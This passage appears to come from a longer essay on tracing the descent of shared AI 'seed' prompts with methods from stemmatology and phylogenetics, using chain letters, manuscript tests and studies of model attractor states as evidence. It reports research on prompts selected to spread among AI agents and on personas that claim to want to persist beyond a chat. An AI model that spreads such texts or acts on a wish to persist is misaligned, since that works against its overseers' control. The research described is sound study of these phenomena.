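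Joining the closest pair each time would be simpler, but this goes wrong when some copies have changed much more than others. Suppose two users have chatbots pad out B and D, so that the branches to B and D have length 6, while the branches to A and C and the middle branch each have length 1. A and C are now the closest pair, 3 apart, because neither has changed much, while A is 7 away from B, its true neighbour. Q is still lowest for the correct pairs, at −32 compared with −30 for the rest. Users who have a chatbot rewrite a prompt will create many such uneven branches.

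Larger collections can also produce worse trees. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi, who used a different tree-building method based on groups of four, found that trees worked best for up to about 25 items and got worse by about 40. They suggest dividing a large set into clusters and building trees from those, which suits a collection of prompts that already falls into families.

### What the chain-letter tree showed

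The lecture slides *Phylogeny* confirm that neighbour-joining produced the tree of chain letters. Bennett and colleagues called the tree almost a "perfect" phylogeny, meaning that it nearly always grouped letters with the same feature together. They then used it to work out the order in which the features appeared.

The earliest letters had religious titles and claimed to come from the Netherlands. At one point in the tree, the title became "With love all things are possible", the Netherlands became New England, and General Welch became Gene Welch. Below this point, letters on one branch began to mention St Jude and a sum of $470,000. Most letters on that branch also had a story about a Californian woman's car repairs, and had 51 days instead of six in the story about Welch. On another branch, the title became one about kissing someone you love.

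In most early letters, General Welch "lost his life" and received money before "his death". In later ones, Gene Welch "lost his wife" and the money came before "her death". The changes to "wife" and "her" came together, as making only one of them would have left nonsense. Unfamiliar names changed most often, probably because typists couldn't notice mistakes in names they didn't recognise.

One letter, L28, didn't fit. It had the car story, but it also had $70,000 and the title "Gen." for Welch, which otherwise appeared only in older letters. Bennett and colleagues concluded that someone had written L28, or possibly the related L21, with two letters at hand.

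Good grouping is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers checked features of the same text they had compressed. Letters that share a long story are similar partly because of that story. A fairer test uses information the program never had, such as dates. In *Chain Letter Evolution*, VanArsdale (1998) worked through a much larger set of dated letters by hand, and he later revised the essay to take account of the tree. The two sources overlap slightly, as 13 of Bennett's dated letters are also in VanArsdale's archive.

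VanArsdale thinks that, as in the tree, the letters with the "love" and "kiss" titles both descend from a letter with a Bible verse about believing as its title. His dates also support the tree's order for the later changes, as St Jude first appears in his archive in June 1987 and the car story in July 1988. But the tree shows the car story and the change from six days to 51 at a single point, while the oldest letter with the car story still has six days, so the change to 51 came slightly later.

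The history of the titles is less certain. Bennett and colleagues thought that the "love" title came before the "kiss" title, partly because of the sum Welch received. It was $775,000 in the oldest group, $7,755,000 under the "love" title and $7,755 under the "kiss" title, and the simplest sequence of changes puts $7,755,000 in the middle. VanArsdale found three untitled letters from early 1983 whose text was nearly the same as that of both groups. He thinks someone lost the old title from the top of a photocopy and other people then added the two new titles independently. The sums could still have changed in the order that Bennett and colleagues proposed if the untitled letters had $7,755,000. VanArsdale admits that some other histories are about as likely as his.

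He also warns that long additions can exaggerate how closely two letters are related. He suggests replacing each variable passage with a short code before running the program, so that a new paragraph counts as one change rather than hundreds of characters. Coding seeds this way would stop a pasted block of rules from outweighing all the small differences in the rest of the text.

### Similarity and descent

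*Phylogenetics of chain letters?* (2019), a post on the Phylogenetic Networks blog, makes the most direct criticism of the study. It mainly objects that the study had no defined characters. In biology, a character is a feature that can take different forms, such as the number of toes, and a researcher can ask when each form arose. Compression combines all similarities into a single measure. Two letters may be alike because they inherited the same change, which is evidence that they belong together, or only because both kept wording that other letters later changed, which is not.

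An earlier post on the blog, *Non-model distances in phylogenetics* (2014), adds changes that arise twice independently and changes that a later copyist reverses. Bennett and colleagues also give an example of likeness without copying. Their measure marked two students' programming homework as unusually similar. The students, who had been promised they would not be punished, said they had discussed the problem but written their answers separately.

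The objection about old wording is weaker if the distances grow in proportion to the number of changes, because neighbour-joining then corrects for wording that nobody altered. In the example with the padded copies, A and C were closest because both had kept the old text, but neighbour-joining still put A with B. However, compression distances are not guaranteed to grow this way, and no such correction exists for a change that two people made independently. VanArsdale found "wife" in a letter from 1975, long before that wording became standard, and thinks the change probably happened many times.

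The 2019 post also objects to drawing a tree at all. Neighbour-joining returns a tree for any table of distances, even a random one. The post therefore ran the chain-letter distances through NeighborNet, a program that draws a web of boxes wherever the data support conflicting groupings. The result was not very tree-like, and each letter sat at the end of a long line. The long lines are consistent with a tree, since they only mean that each letter has many changes of its own. The boxes are a stronger objection, but the conflict they show could come from people mixing letters or from an inaccurate distance. Several groups were still fairly clear, and the post accepts that they may reflect the real history.

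Merivuori and Roos, in *Some Observations on the Applicability of Normalized Compression Distance to Stemmatology*, tested the method on texts from an experiment in which people copied a text by hand and the researchers recorded who copied from what. The program received 37 of the 67 copies, some with large gaps. The score measures how often the tree correctly shows, for any three copies, which of two is nearer to the third. Guessing gives about 50%, and the best known method reached 76%. Compression reached 53%, although it had done well on simpler collections.

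The main fault was that the method grouped copies with text missing from the same places, whatever their ancestry. When Merivuori and Roos filled each gap with words chosen at random from the same place in other copies, the score rose to 61%. But to do this they had to line the texts up first, a step Bennett and colleagues had used compression to avoid. People often post only part of a seed, so missing text would probably cause the same problem in a collection of prompts.

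Bryant (2016), in *The problems with distance-based phylogenetic relationships*, acknowledges that distances discard information but notes that methods based on them have proved useful and popular. The dated chain letters suggest using distances to find the main groups of prompts, since the tree got the main groups of letters right but was less reliable about the order of closely spaced changes. A researcher could build the tree several times, with different distances or with some passages left out, and keep only the groups that appear each time. Working out finer relationships requires comparing the copies passage by passage, as VanArsdale did.

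### Why the tree has no starting point

The distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A, so a table of distances doesn't show which copy came first. The four-copy tree has five branches, and the oldest text could lie on any of them without changing the distances. If it lies on the middle branch, A and B descend from one lost copy and C and D from another. If it lies on the branch that leads to A, B, C and D have a common ancestor that A doesn't share.

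Roos, Heikkilä and Myllymäki measured how much this matters, again using hand-copied texts whose history they knew. A neighbour-joining tree scored 67.9% for its shape but only 58.5% for the direction of its branches, which the method does not infer.

To turn such a tree into a stemma, someone has to choose the root, the point that stands for the common ancestor. Bennett and colleagues put it near L15, one of the oldest dated letters. They then argued that the letters around L15 were the oldest group, partly because it included L4 and L15, the two oldest of the 14 dated letters. L15's position near the root is no evidence for this, because they had chosen the root's position based on L15's age. L4's date does support them, and so does the large number of misspelt names in the group, which suggests a time when people retyped letters more often. More dates would have helped, but the project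 began as a hobby and most of the letters came without any. On their *Chain Letters Home Page* (1999), they encourage readers to send new letters to VanArsdale, preferably with the envelope and postmark.

Another option is to put the root halfway along the longest path through the tree. *LLM DNA* (2025) does this for a neighbour-joining tree of language models, and the result generally matches the order in which the models came out. The method assumes that all branches change at about the same speed. If a chatbot thoroughly rewrote a seed, the new version's branch could be so long that the halfway point falls on it, and the rewrite would then appear to have split off first.

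Biologists often include an outsider to find the root of a tree. Bennett and colleagues added a chicken to a tree of mammals, and the root belongs where the chicken's branch joins the rest. For a family of seeds, the outsider would be a prompt that shares some of their wording but certainly split off earlier. An unrelated prompt wouldn't work, because it would be about equally far from every copy. A suitable outsider may be hard to find when nobody knows the family's early history.

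Neighbour-joining also puts every surviving copy at the end of a branch, as though none were the parent of another. With seeds, the parent may well survive in the same forum thread. The parent's branch should then have a length close to zero, but a small error in the distances can hide this. A single miscopied word, such as "minor" for "mirror", can be better evidence of which copy came first, because the wording that makes no sense is probably the later one.

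## Using shared errors to find common ancestors

In the nineteenth century, editors of ancient and medieval texts based a method on errors made in copying, such as "minor" for "mirror". Most (2019) describes it as an attempt at a mechanical procedure, so that editors would not constantly have to use personal judgement to choose between manuscripts.

The method is named after Karl Lachmann, a German classical scholar famous for reconstructing the lost manuscript behind the surviving copies of Lucretius. The name overstates his role. Paolo Chiesa, in a chapter of the *Handbook of Stemmatology* (Roelli, 2020), attributes the method to many scholars over more than a century. In another chapter of the handbook, Paolo Trovato credits the French medievalist Gaston Paris with first applying the method's central rule systematically, in 1872. Maas's *Textkritik* (1927) then reduced the method to a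 few pages of numbered rules.

Maas assumes that every copyist works from a single earlier copy and makes at least one new change. People who share prompts often do neither, but the rules are easiest to follow in a case where both assumptions hold.

### From four copies to a lost one

Suppose that four copies of an invented prompt survive:

| Copy | Text |
|---|---|
| 1 | You are Lantern. Remember the garden. Answer in two sentences. |
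| 2 | You are Lanturn. Remember the garden. Answer in three sentences, please. |
| 3 | You are Lanturn. Remember your garden. Answer in three sentences. |
| 4 | You are Lanturn. Remember your garden. Answer in three short sentences. |

A critic lines up the copies and lists the places where they differ. Here there are five: the spelling of the name, "the" or "your", "two" or "three", and the extra words "please" and "short".

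The critic then tries to work out which reading at each place is later. "Lanturn" looks like a misspelling of "Lantern", so it is probably later, although people sometimes give personas odd names on purpose. Copyists also tend to replace strange words with familiar ones, so the stranger reading is often older. Roelli's handbook dates this idea to the first two centuries AD, when the grammarian Probus and later the physician Galen applied it. The idea is less reliable for persona prompts, because some users deliberately make them stranger. Neither clue shows whether "two" or "three" is the later reading.

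Next, the critic groups the copies by the changes they share. Copies 2, 3 and 4 all have "Lanturn", so they probably descend from one copy that introduced it. Copies 1 and 2 both have "the garden", but this is no reason to group them if "the" is the original wording, because any accurate copyist would have kept it. Critics call all changes from the original errors, even deliberate ones.

As evidence of a common ancestor, Chiesa asks for errors that two copyists are unlikely to make separately and that a later copyist is unlikely to correct. "Your" for "the" is weak evidence because two copyists could easily make that change independently. A typing mistake that any spellchecker underlines is also weak, since a later copyist is likely to fix it.

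Chiesa's real example is Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius, which has three main manuscripts. Two of them have the senseless "actibus" where the third correctly has "ac talibus", so Chiesa concludes that the two share a lost ancestor. The same two have the common word "nimium" in place of the rare "mimum", but Chiesa gives this little weight because two scribes could easily have made that substitution independently. All three manuscripts have a form of "fama" (fame) where Seneca must have written "faba" (bean), part of a Roman idiom that medieval scribes didn't know. All three therefore go back to a copy that already had this error.

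Copy 4 has every change that copy 3 has, plus one of its own. Under Maas's rules, copy 4 derives from copy 3, and an editor who wants the original text can set copy 4 aside. Sometimes a single passage is enough to prove that one copy derives from another. Maas gives the example of a manuscript whose damage explains a gap in another. The equivalent for a prompt might be a post that a website cut off at its length limit and a later copy on another site that stops in the middle of the same word.

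Setting derived copies aside also avoids mistaking the most common reading for the original one, which is easily done with popular prompts. If 500 people paste copy 3, "your garden" becomes the most common reading, but those 500 copies add no evidence about the original beyond what copy 3 contains. Copy 4 and the 500 others still belong in the stemma for tracing how the prompt spread, because each records a hop.

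Copies 2 and 3 share "Lanturn", but each has a change that the other lacks, so neither can be the other's parent. They must both descend from a lost copy, which textual critics would label with a Greek letter such as α. Only copy 2 has "please", so α lacked it. Copy 2 shares "the garden" with copy 1, which is outside the group, so α had it too. The text of α was therefore "You are Lanturn. Remember the garden. Answer in three sentences."

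The critic can now compare α with copy 1 to reconstruct the common ancestor of all four copies, which Maas calls the archetype. It probably had the name "Lantern". But one branch has "two sentences" and the other has "three", and the critic can't use the rules to choose between them. Copies 2, 3 and 4 count as only one piece of evidence for "three", because they all got it from α. With a third independent branch, the critic could choose. Even then, the archetype might not be what the author first wrote, as the missing bean in Seneca shows.

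Exact copying causes a different problem. If an exact copy of α survived, a critic couldn't tell from the wording whether copies 2 and 3 came from that copy or from α itself. Maas acknowledges this limit for manuscripts, where perfect copies of long texts are rare. Exact copies of seeds are common, so it makes sense to treat identical posts as one text and use dates, links and comments to work out their order.

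### Bédier's objection

The tie between "two" and "three" arises because the tree splits into only two branches at the top. In 1928 Joseph Bédier, a former pupil of Gaston Paris, reported that 105 of the 110 trees he had collected for medieval French texts did the same. He didn't believe history could be so regular. As the University of Helsinki's *Bédier, Joseph* explains, he suspected that editors wanted two equal branches so they could choose whichever reading they liked. He also thought the method itself encouraged editors to keep dividing the copies until only two groups were left. Bédier gave up on reconstruction, and his followers print one good manuscript instead of a text assembled from several.

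Later collections of trees give lower figures. *On the Transmission of Texts* (Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau, 2025) puts modern estimates at between 70% and 83%, which still needs explaining.

Maas replied in 1937 by counting possibilities. Three surviving copies can be related in 22 ways, and 12 of these have a two-way split at the top. *How Many Stemmata with Root Degree k?* (Hoenen, Eger and Gehrke, 2017) extended the count to more copies. The share of two-way splits rises to about 60% for ten copies and then hardly changes. This is well below what editors report, but the count includes trees in which the topmost copy survives and has only one line of descent. Bédier's collection probably contained no such trees. Without them, the share is 12 out of 13 for three copies and about 80% for ten, which is close to the modern figures. However, the argument treats every possible tree as equally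 likely, and nothing about copying makes them so.

Another reply is that manuscripts get lost, and a stemma shows only the lines that left survivors. If ten people copied an original and the descendants of eight have disappeared, an honest editor will draw two branches. Camps and colleagues simulated this with a model in which each manuscript has a certain chance of producing a copy and a certain chance of disappearing in every three-month step. Copying stops after 250 simulated years, and losses continue for another 250. They simulated 10,000 starting manuscripts for each combination of copying and loss rates, then drew the tree that an ideal editor would draw from the survivors.

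They compared the simulation's results with French tales of chivalry and consider Bédier's question settled. They also estimate that up to 60% of these works and 99% of the manuscripts are lost. The simulation is a better answer than Maas's count because it models the copying process. It can show that two-way splits don't require biased editors, though it can't rule out that some editors were biased.

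Seeds may well produce trees of a different shape. Dozens of people can paste from one popular post, and the post often survives along with many of its copies, so a critic would expect some splits to have many branches. If a researcher's trees kept splitting in two, either most of the copies would be missing or the researcher would be reading too much into small differences.

### Counting the changes

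Parsimony automates much of what scholars do by hand with Maas's rules. A program works out the fewest changes each proposed tree would need to produce the surviving copies, then looks for the tree with the lowest total. The four copies above differ in five places, and the tree described there needs one change for each place, which is the fewest any tree could need.

A change that occurs in only one copy, such as "please", adds one to every tree's total, so it doesn't help group the copies. Only changes that several copies share can favour one tree over another, as in the older method. A missing paragraph can count as one change however long it is, as VanArsdale recommended for chain letters.

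Unlike Maas's method, the program doesn't need anyone to decide beforehand which readings are later. It produces a tree without a root, like the trees built from distances, so someone still has to choose one. By default, the program also counts all changes equally. A critic who thinks a garbled string of symbols is better evidence than a swapped pronoun has to give it more weight, which brings back some of the judgement that Lachmann's followers hoped to avoid.

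### Four copies that fit no tree

Here are four other copies of the invented prompt:

| Copy | Text | Name misspelt? | Garden sentence missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | You are Lantern. Remember the garden. Answer in three sentences. | No | No |
| A | You are Lanturn. Remember the garden. Answer in three sentences. | Yes | No |
| C | You are Lantern. Answer in three sentences. | No | Yes |
| E | You are Lanturn. Answer in three sentences. | Yes | Yes |

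Without E, two changes are enough to explain the copies. F has the original wording, one person misspelt the name to make A, and another dropped a sentence to make C. E has the same misspelling as A and lacks the same sentence as C, and no tree can account for all four copies with only two changes.

Four copies can be paired in three ways. Pairing A with E requires the misspelling to arise only once but the garden sentence to change twice, for a total of three changes. Pairing C with E requires one change to the sentence and two to the spelling, which is also three. Pairing A with C, and E with F, requires four. Parsimony therefore rules out the last arrangement but leaves the other two tied.

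Several histories would produce these copies:

- E's copyist worked from A and happened to drop the same sentence that C's copyist had dropped.
- E's copyist worked from C and happened to misspell the name in the same way as A's.
- E came from A, and C came from E after someone corrected the spelling. Here the misspelling happened once and a later copyist reversed it.
- E's copyist had both A and C, and pasted the first sentence of one above the last sentence of the other.

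The first two are cases of convergence, similarity that arises without copying or common descent, and the last is contamination. A is unlikely to come from E, because although anyone can correct "Lanturn", hardly anyone who had seen only E could restore the missing sentence about the garden. Two people could easily drop the same short sentence independently to save space. The text offers little other evidence for choosing between the histories, and a comment such as "I combined two versions from this thread" would be more useful than any calculation.

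The same check works for any two places that each have two readings. If all four combinations occur, something other than simple descent has happened. Geneticists use it to detect the mixing of DNA from two parents. A program can apply the check to every pair of places in a long prompt and list the copies involved in each conflict. If most of the conflicts disappear when one copy is left out, that copy is probably mixed. Camps and Cafiero, building on Eric Poole's work from the 1970s, instead remove places from the comparison to get rid of contamination before they draw a tree. Their method leaves some of these decisions to the scholar.

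### Copies with more than one parent

Contamination can erase the evidence that it happened. Chiesa describes a scribe with two manuscripts who notices the mistakes in each and corrects them from the other. The resulting copy has no obvious errors, so an editor may take it for the best surviving text and even place it at the top of the stemma.

A chatbot could do the same to a seed in seconds. If a user asked it to combine A and C and fix any problems, it might well return a text with the correct spelling and the garden sentence, exactly as in F. F would then look like the ancestor of A and C, even though it was made from them.

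Maas thought that few scribes would switch back and forth between two manuscripts, because it was too laborious. More often, he thought, someone noted readings from a second manuscript in the margin and a later scribe chose between them. Combining prompts is much easier. A forum thread may show five versions of a seed, and a user can paste together the opening of one and the ending of another. Agents can also mix texts without anyone asking them to, as Papadopoulos and colleagues' agents did with their default instructions.

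According to Maas, no remedy existed for contamination. Later critics were less pessimistic. Cesare Segre distinguished between copyists who pick individual readings from a second source and those who switch to another source partway through. The second case is easier to deal with because, if the first half of a long spore keeps agreeing with one copy and the second half with another, a researcher can draw a separate tree for each half. Howe took a similar approach to Chaucer's Wife of Bath's Prologue, showing the relationship between the Hengwrt and Ellesmere manuscripts separately for the first and last quarters.

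For scattered borrowings, Jacques Froger suggested counting the variants that support each conflicting grouping. If 15 variants support one grouping and one supports another, he gives the first a probability of 15/16, or about 94%. This is only loosely a probability, because one strange error can be better evidence than several errors that are easy to make. The count is still useful for finding a mixed copy's main parent.

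Maas observed that obvious faults, especially gaps, pass from parent to child but hardly ever from one branch to another, because a copyist who consults a second version has little reason to adopt its gaps. This is some evidence against the idea that E lacks a sentence because its copyist followed C, unless the copyist preferred the shorter version. Maas also noted that contamination is less likely when one branch continues under a new name, because its copyists no longer come across the other branches. If someone renamed Lantern "Ember", people who searched for Ember would be unlikely to find the Lantern versions and mix them in.

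### Networks and the Coherence-Based Genealogical Method

A network diagram can show a conflict that a tree cannot. For the four Lantern copies, the network is a square with F and E at opposite corners. The sides between F and A and between C and E represent the spelling, and the other two represent the garden sentence. In a larger network, long narrow boxes mean one grouping has much more support than the conflicting one, and boxes with equal sides mean the evidence is balanced.

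The square looks the same whether copyists made a change twice, reversed one or mixed two copies. It also has no direction, so any corner could be the mixed copy. If "Lanturn" was the author's own spelling and someone later added the garden sentence, then E is the oldest text and F may be the one with two parents. A network is therefore a good way to find suspicious copies, but explaining them takes other evidence.

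The Coherence-Based Genealogical Method uses judgements about the direction of change from the start. Gerd Mink developed it for the Greek New Testament, which survives in thousands of copies with much mixing. Spencer, Wachtel and Howe, in *The Greek Vorlage of the Syra Harclensis*, compared Mink's approach with parsimony on a group of Greek texts of the Letter of James.

At each place where the copies differ, a critic first decides which reading gave rise to which. A program then compares every pair of copies and counts how often each has the earlier reading. The one that has it more often is a potential ancestor of the other. Finally, for each copy, the critic looks for a small set of potential ancestors that can account for it.

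If a critic decides that "Lantern" and the garden sentence are original, F is a potential ancestor of the other three copies. A and C each have an earlier reading where the other has a later one, so neither is a potential ancestor of the other. E's potential ancestors are F, A and C. Either A or C alone can account for E if E's copyist made one new change, while A and C together account for it with no new change. The method makes explicit the choice between a second parent and an extra change, and leaves that choice to the critic.

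The approach suits prompts in one respect, because it orders wordings rather than the posts that contain them, so an old text in a late post doesn't cause a problem. But it relates surviving texts to one another and doesn't reconstruct the lost copies between them. If the critic is wrong about which readings are earlier, the approach can also get the direction of descent between texts wrong.

### Testing the methods

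The best-known application of computer methods to manuscripts appeared in *Nature* in 1998. Barbrook, Howe, Blake and Robinson studied the Wife of Bath's Prologue, part of Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*. BlueSci (2022) reports that they analysed 850 lines in 58 surviving manuscripts with two different tree-building methods. According to hellog (2020), a blog on the history of English, they left 14 manuscripts, almost a quarter, out of the final analysis, in some cases because the scribe might have used several sources, and drew the tree for the other 44.

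The team concluded from the tree and other evidence that Chaucer's own copy was "not a finished or fair copy, but a working draft". It may have contained alternative versions and notes about what to add or delete. If so, two scribes could have copied different wordings that were both Chaucer's. A seed's author can cause the same confusion by editing a post after people have started to copy it. Neither version is then an error, and a critic who attributes one to a copyist will infer a copyist who never existed.

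Nobody knows the true history of Chaucer's manuscripts, so the study can't show how accurate the methods are. To measure accuracy, researchers use copies that volunteers made by hand, because they know the history of those copies. In 2004, Matthew Spencer and colleagues published a set of 21 copies of a passage of about 950 words from an English version of *Parzival*, a medieval German romance. Another team made 13 copies of a French text of similar length. Roos and Heikkilä described the largest set, Heinrichi, in 2009. It contains the 67 copies on which compression did so badly.

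The University of Helsinki used all three in a public challenge and published the scores. As in the compression test, guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | Heinrichi | The two smaller sets |
|---|---|---|
| Roos, Heikkilä and Myllymäki's method | 76.0% | 79.9% and 76.9% |
| Parsimony | 74.4% | 77.8% and 74.5% |
| Neighbour-joining | 64.4% | 81.5% and 76.2% |
| NeighborNet | 59.1% | 77.8% and 70.2% |

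The method in the first row resembles parsimony, but it measures each change by the amount of information needed to describe that change. Neighbour-joining did slightly better than parsimony on the smaller sets, but parsimony was ten points ahead on Heinrichi. Heinrichi has more copies and large gaps, and three sets are too few to tell which of these made the difference. Since people often post only part of a seed, Heinrichi is probably the better guide to how the methods would do on prompts.

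These scores are useful for comparing methods, but they measure little of some things a stemma is meant to show. Roos and colleagues defined the task as finding a directed graph, which can show the direction of copying and copies with two parents, but the score rewards neither. It also gives NeighborNet no credit for showing where the evidence conflicts, which is the main reason to use a network.

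The challenge also included a fourth set, a real tradition with no known solution. An expert judged the trees submitted for it and found neither of the two entries plausible and useful. A method that gets three in four comparisons right can evidently still produce a tree that a specialist wouldn't accept.

### A known-history test for prompts

All these sets came from people copying by hand, and such copyists mostly keep the wording. To find out how well the methods work on prompts, researchers would need to record how people and language models copy prompts. Pompei, Loreto and Tria (2018) offer a useful example in Copystree, an online game in which players copy texts from one another while the software records every step.

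A version for prompts could start with several harmless seeds written by different people. The researchers would plan each family in advance, so that some copies lead to many others and some to none. At each step, a person or a model would paste the text, shorten it, improve it, translate it or merge it with a second copy. The researchers would record each copy's parent or parents, the instruction, the model and its settings. They would then hide many of the copies, cut pieces out of some of the others and give what is left to analysts who don't know the plan.

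The scoring should measure whether the analysts found the direction of copying, spotted the merged copies and recovered the wording of the hidden ones, none of which the Helsinki score covers. Analysts should also lose points for joining two unrelated seeds into one family because the same model rewrote both.

The closest material so far is the agent transcripts from Papadopoulos and colleagues. Their chains branch wherever one agent infected several newcomers, so they contain small family trees whose true structure is known. The researchers measured the text's spread and how far it had moved from the original, but did not test whether anyone could rebuild the trees from the wording.

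A purpose-built test could be much larger than the work with volunteers, because a model can produce thousands of copies in the evening it takes a person to copy a few hundred words by hand. Researchers could make hundreds of traditions instead of three and vary one thing at a time, such as the share of copies that a model rewrites, from one in fifty to one in ten to one in two. They could then see how much rewriting or merging it takes before the tree is no better than a guess.

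## When similar prompts have no common ancestor

Two seeds can resemble each other even though neither author saw the other's text. If both describe an awakening, a spiral and a voice that wants to go on existing after the chat ends, their authors may simply have asked the same chatbot for something mystical and received its usual phrases. In that case the resemblance is convergence, and a stemma that joins the two seeds is wrong. This risk grows with how often models write this way without being shown an example.

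### Complaints about stolen ideas

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez argues that the main spiral themes arose independently in most cases. Her evidence is that users were upset when other people's posts contained insights they had reached with their own chatbot, and thought that someone had leaked, copied or stolen them. Someone who had knowingly pasted a seed from Reddit would probably not be surprised to see its ideas there.

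This evidence is indirect, and Lopez doesn't say how many users complained. People forget where they picked up a phrase. They may also paste a seed without realising that it shaped everything the chatbot wrote afterwards. A chatbot that can search the web may draw on a stranger's post without its user noticing. Lopez couldn't tell how much the personas shared an ideology and how much their themes merely converged, and she left the same question open about their use of the word "ache".

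One commenter on the essay had recorded themes that recurred in the output of earlier models, including dreams, the void, weaving and recursion. In one example, which the commenter posted in September 2023, Llama 2 70B broke off a third-person story to describe its own text generation. That was 16 months before Lopez's earliest cases. Recursion is also a favourite topic of the spiral personas, but the commenter had never seen a model use "ache" for its lack of continuity. Another commenter suspected that the personas did descend from earlier episodes, such as the published conversations with Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, and expected the same parts to recombine in a new form if all the spiral texts disappeared. The themes could therefore be older than the seeds, while particular words or combinations spread by copying.

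### Themes in newly written prompts

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this more directly. If selection had produced the six themes their prompts came to share, those themes should be much rarer in prompts that had never undergone selection.

The researchers therefore asked Kimi K2.5, the model that had rewritten the prompts, to write ten new ones for each belief or action, using the instructions from the selection runs. They then repeated this with reworded instructions, which no longer mentioned that agents would lose their context and gave the SOUL.md file a more neutral name. Claude judged which themes each prompt contained.

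| Theme | New prompts, reworded request | New prompts, original request | Prompts after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, waves, echoes or mirrors | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Protocols and establishing order | 99% | 85% | 93% |
| Consciousness or persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Imitation technical language | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| Science-fiction "nodes" | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| A coming great unity | 45% | 50% | 14% |

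Most themes were about as common in the new prompts as in the selected ones. Consciousness rose only from 96% to 99%, resonance fell slightly, and the great unity became much rarer. This suggests that the themes come largely from the tendencies of the model that wrote the prompts. It doesn't settle whether the themes also help a text spread, since a model could tend to produce themes that happen to do so.

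How often Kimi K2.5 wrote about consciousness or persistence also depended on the wording of the request. Without the references to losing context, the share of prompts about these themes fell from 96% to 53%, while imitation technical language doubled. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that persistence is relevant to any text meant to spread, which may explain part of the high figure.

The researchers also gave the reworded request to five other models, and four of them used the themes often. Consciousness or persistence appeared in 27% of the prompts from Qwen 3.5 32B and 44% of those from Mistral Large, while "nodes" appeared in 47% of those from GLM-5 and 96% of those from Gemini 3 Flash. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, at 1% for consciousness and 12% for nodes. The researchers couldn't explain this difference, but an explanation might show where the other models' use of these themes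 comes from.

These comparisons could include only models that seldom refused the task. Gemini 3 Flash refused to write the prompts that promoted actions, so its figures come only from the prompts about beliefs, which tend to contain more of these themes. Small differences mean little, because Kimi K2.5 scored 53% for consciousness in one comparison and 55% in the other, apparently for the same request.

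A bigger limit is that the researchers asked for texts that would spread among AI agents, not for seeds, and didn't include GPT-4o. The study also had no comparison group of ordinary system prompts, so it can't show whether models associate the themes with spreading ideas or use them in any dramatic instructions to an AI. Some of these models may also have learned the themes from spiral posts in their training data, in which case their output isn't wholly independent of them.

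### Conversations without a seed

Models can also arrive at such themes when nobody asks for a prompt. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, a technical report Anthropic released with the models in May 2025, describes conversations between two instances of Claude Opus 4 that were told little more than that they had complete freedom. In 90–100% of the conversations, the instances soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank space. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

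Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 of these conversations. The word "consciousness" appeared in all of them, about 96 times on average. The spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5%, and one conversation accounted for 2,725 of its roughly 3,000 uses, so the average of 15 per conversation is misleading. Lopez believed that the bliss state and the spiral personas were instances of the same phenomenon. Consciousness was a common theme in both, but most of Claude's conversations contained no spiral emoji.

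The essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains the pattern as a small bias that builds up. It compares the conversations to asking ChatGPT to reproduce a picture exactly, then to reproduce the result, and so on hundreds of times. A bias too slight to see in one picture eventually produces a gross caricature. Claude may likewise lean slightly towards spiritual talk, perhaps because its makers trained it to be kind and open-minded and it settled on the sort of character who fits that description. This leaning has no chance to show when Claude answers a question about flatworm genetics, but when Claude answers Claude, each reply can take the conversation a little further in the same direction.

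Some of Anthropic's other results fit this explanation. When the two instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual stage. In automated tests that gave the model a task or a role, it reached the bliss state within 50 turns in only about 13% of interactions. Both results suggest that the state takes time to develop and is less likely when the model has something else to do. A user who discusses a chatbot's inner life for weeks, and mostly agrees with it, gives it plenty of time and little else to do. Two such users could end up with similar personas without sharing a prompt.

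Later Claude models most often discuss other topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of tests that Anthropic reported with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, lists the most common main topic for several models, each with 200 conversations of 30 turns. The topic was consciousness for Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%), the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50%), and performativity for Opus 4.6 (about 46%). The consciousness figures are lower than the 90–100% in the earlier card because a conversation can mention consciousness without having it as its main topic. *Section 7*, another page of the summary, gives uncertainty as Mythos Preview's most common topic, at 50%, and reports that 55% of that model's conversations ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation, instead of emoji or bliss.

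Even a string of emoji is poor evidence of a mystical prompt. In another of Anthropic's tests, a user kept sending Mythos Preview the word "hi". The model replied with stories, fun facts or newsletters for 50 to 100 turns, and then with only one or two emoji or a "hi".

Some models other than Claude also reach the bliss state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had seven models from six companies talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages. They gave the models an open-ended instruction and started each dialogue with "Hello!". Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the stages of each dialogue into six phases, the last two of which counted as bliss. Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these phases in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

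Knowing which company made a model is not enough to predict its habits, since two Claude models behaved differently. Lopez-Sola and colleagues point out that models share training data and training methods, so four models with the same habit do not count as four independent discoveries. The judge was also one of the models tested. Still, four of the models converged on the same kind of language without being given a seed.

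The study also tried a 171-word contemplative prompt on the models. Both this prompt and the free dialogues, which had no written prompt, made models more likely to agree that nature is conscious and that truth is relative. So if two personas make these claims, a researcher can't conclude that their users started with the same text.

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that simple prompts telling a model to keep attending to its own processing led GPT, Claude and Gemini models to claim to have experiences. The models' descriptions of this state were more alike than their descriptions of any comparison state. Many seeds may contain a similar instruction. If so, they would produce similar results even when they share no wording.

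Models also have habits that aren't mystical. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics, first with copies of themselves and then with other models. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, and subtracted the average for its topic. Debates between copies of the same model started out alike but moved towards a region typical of that model.

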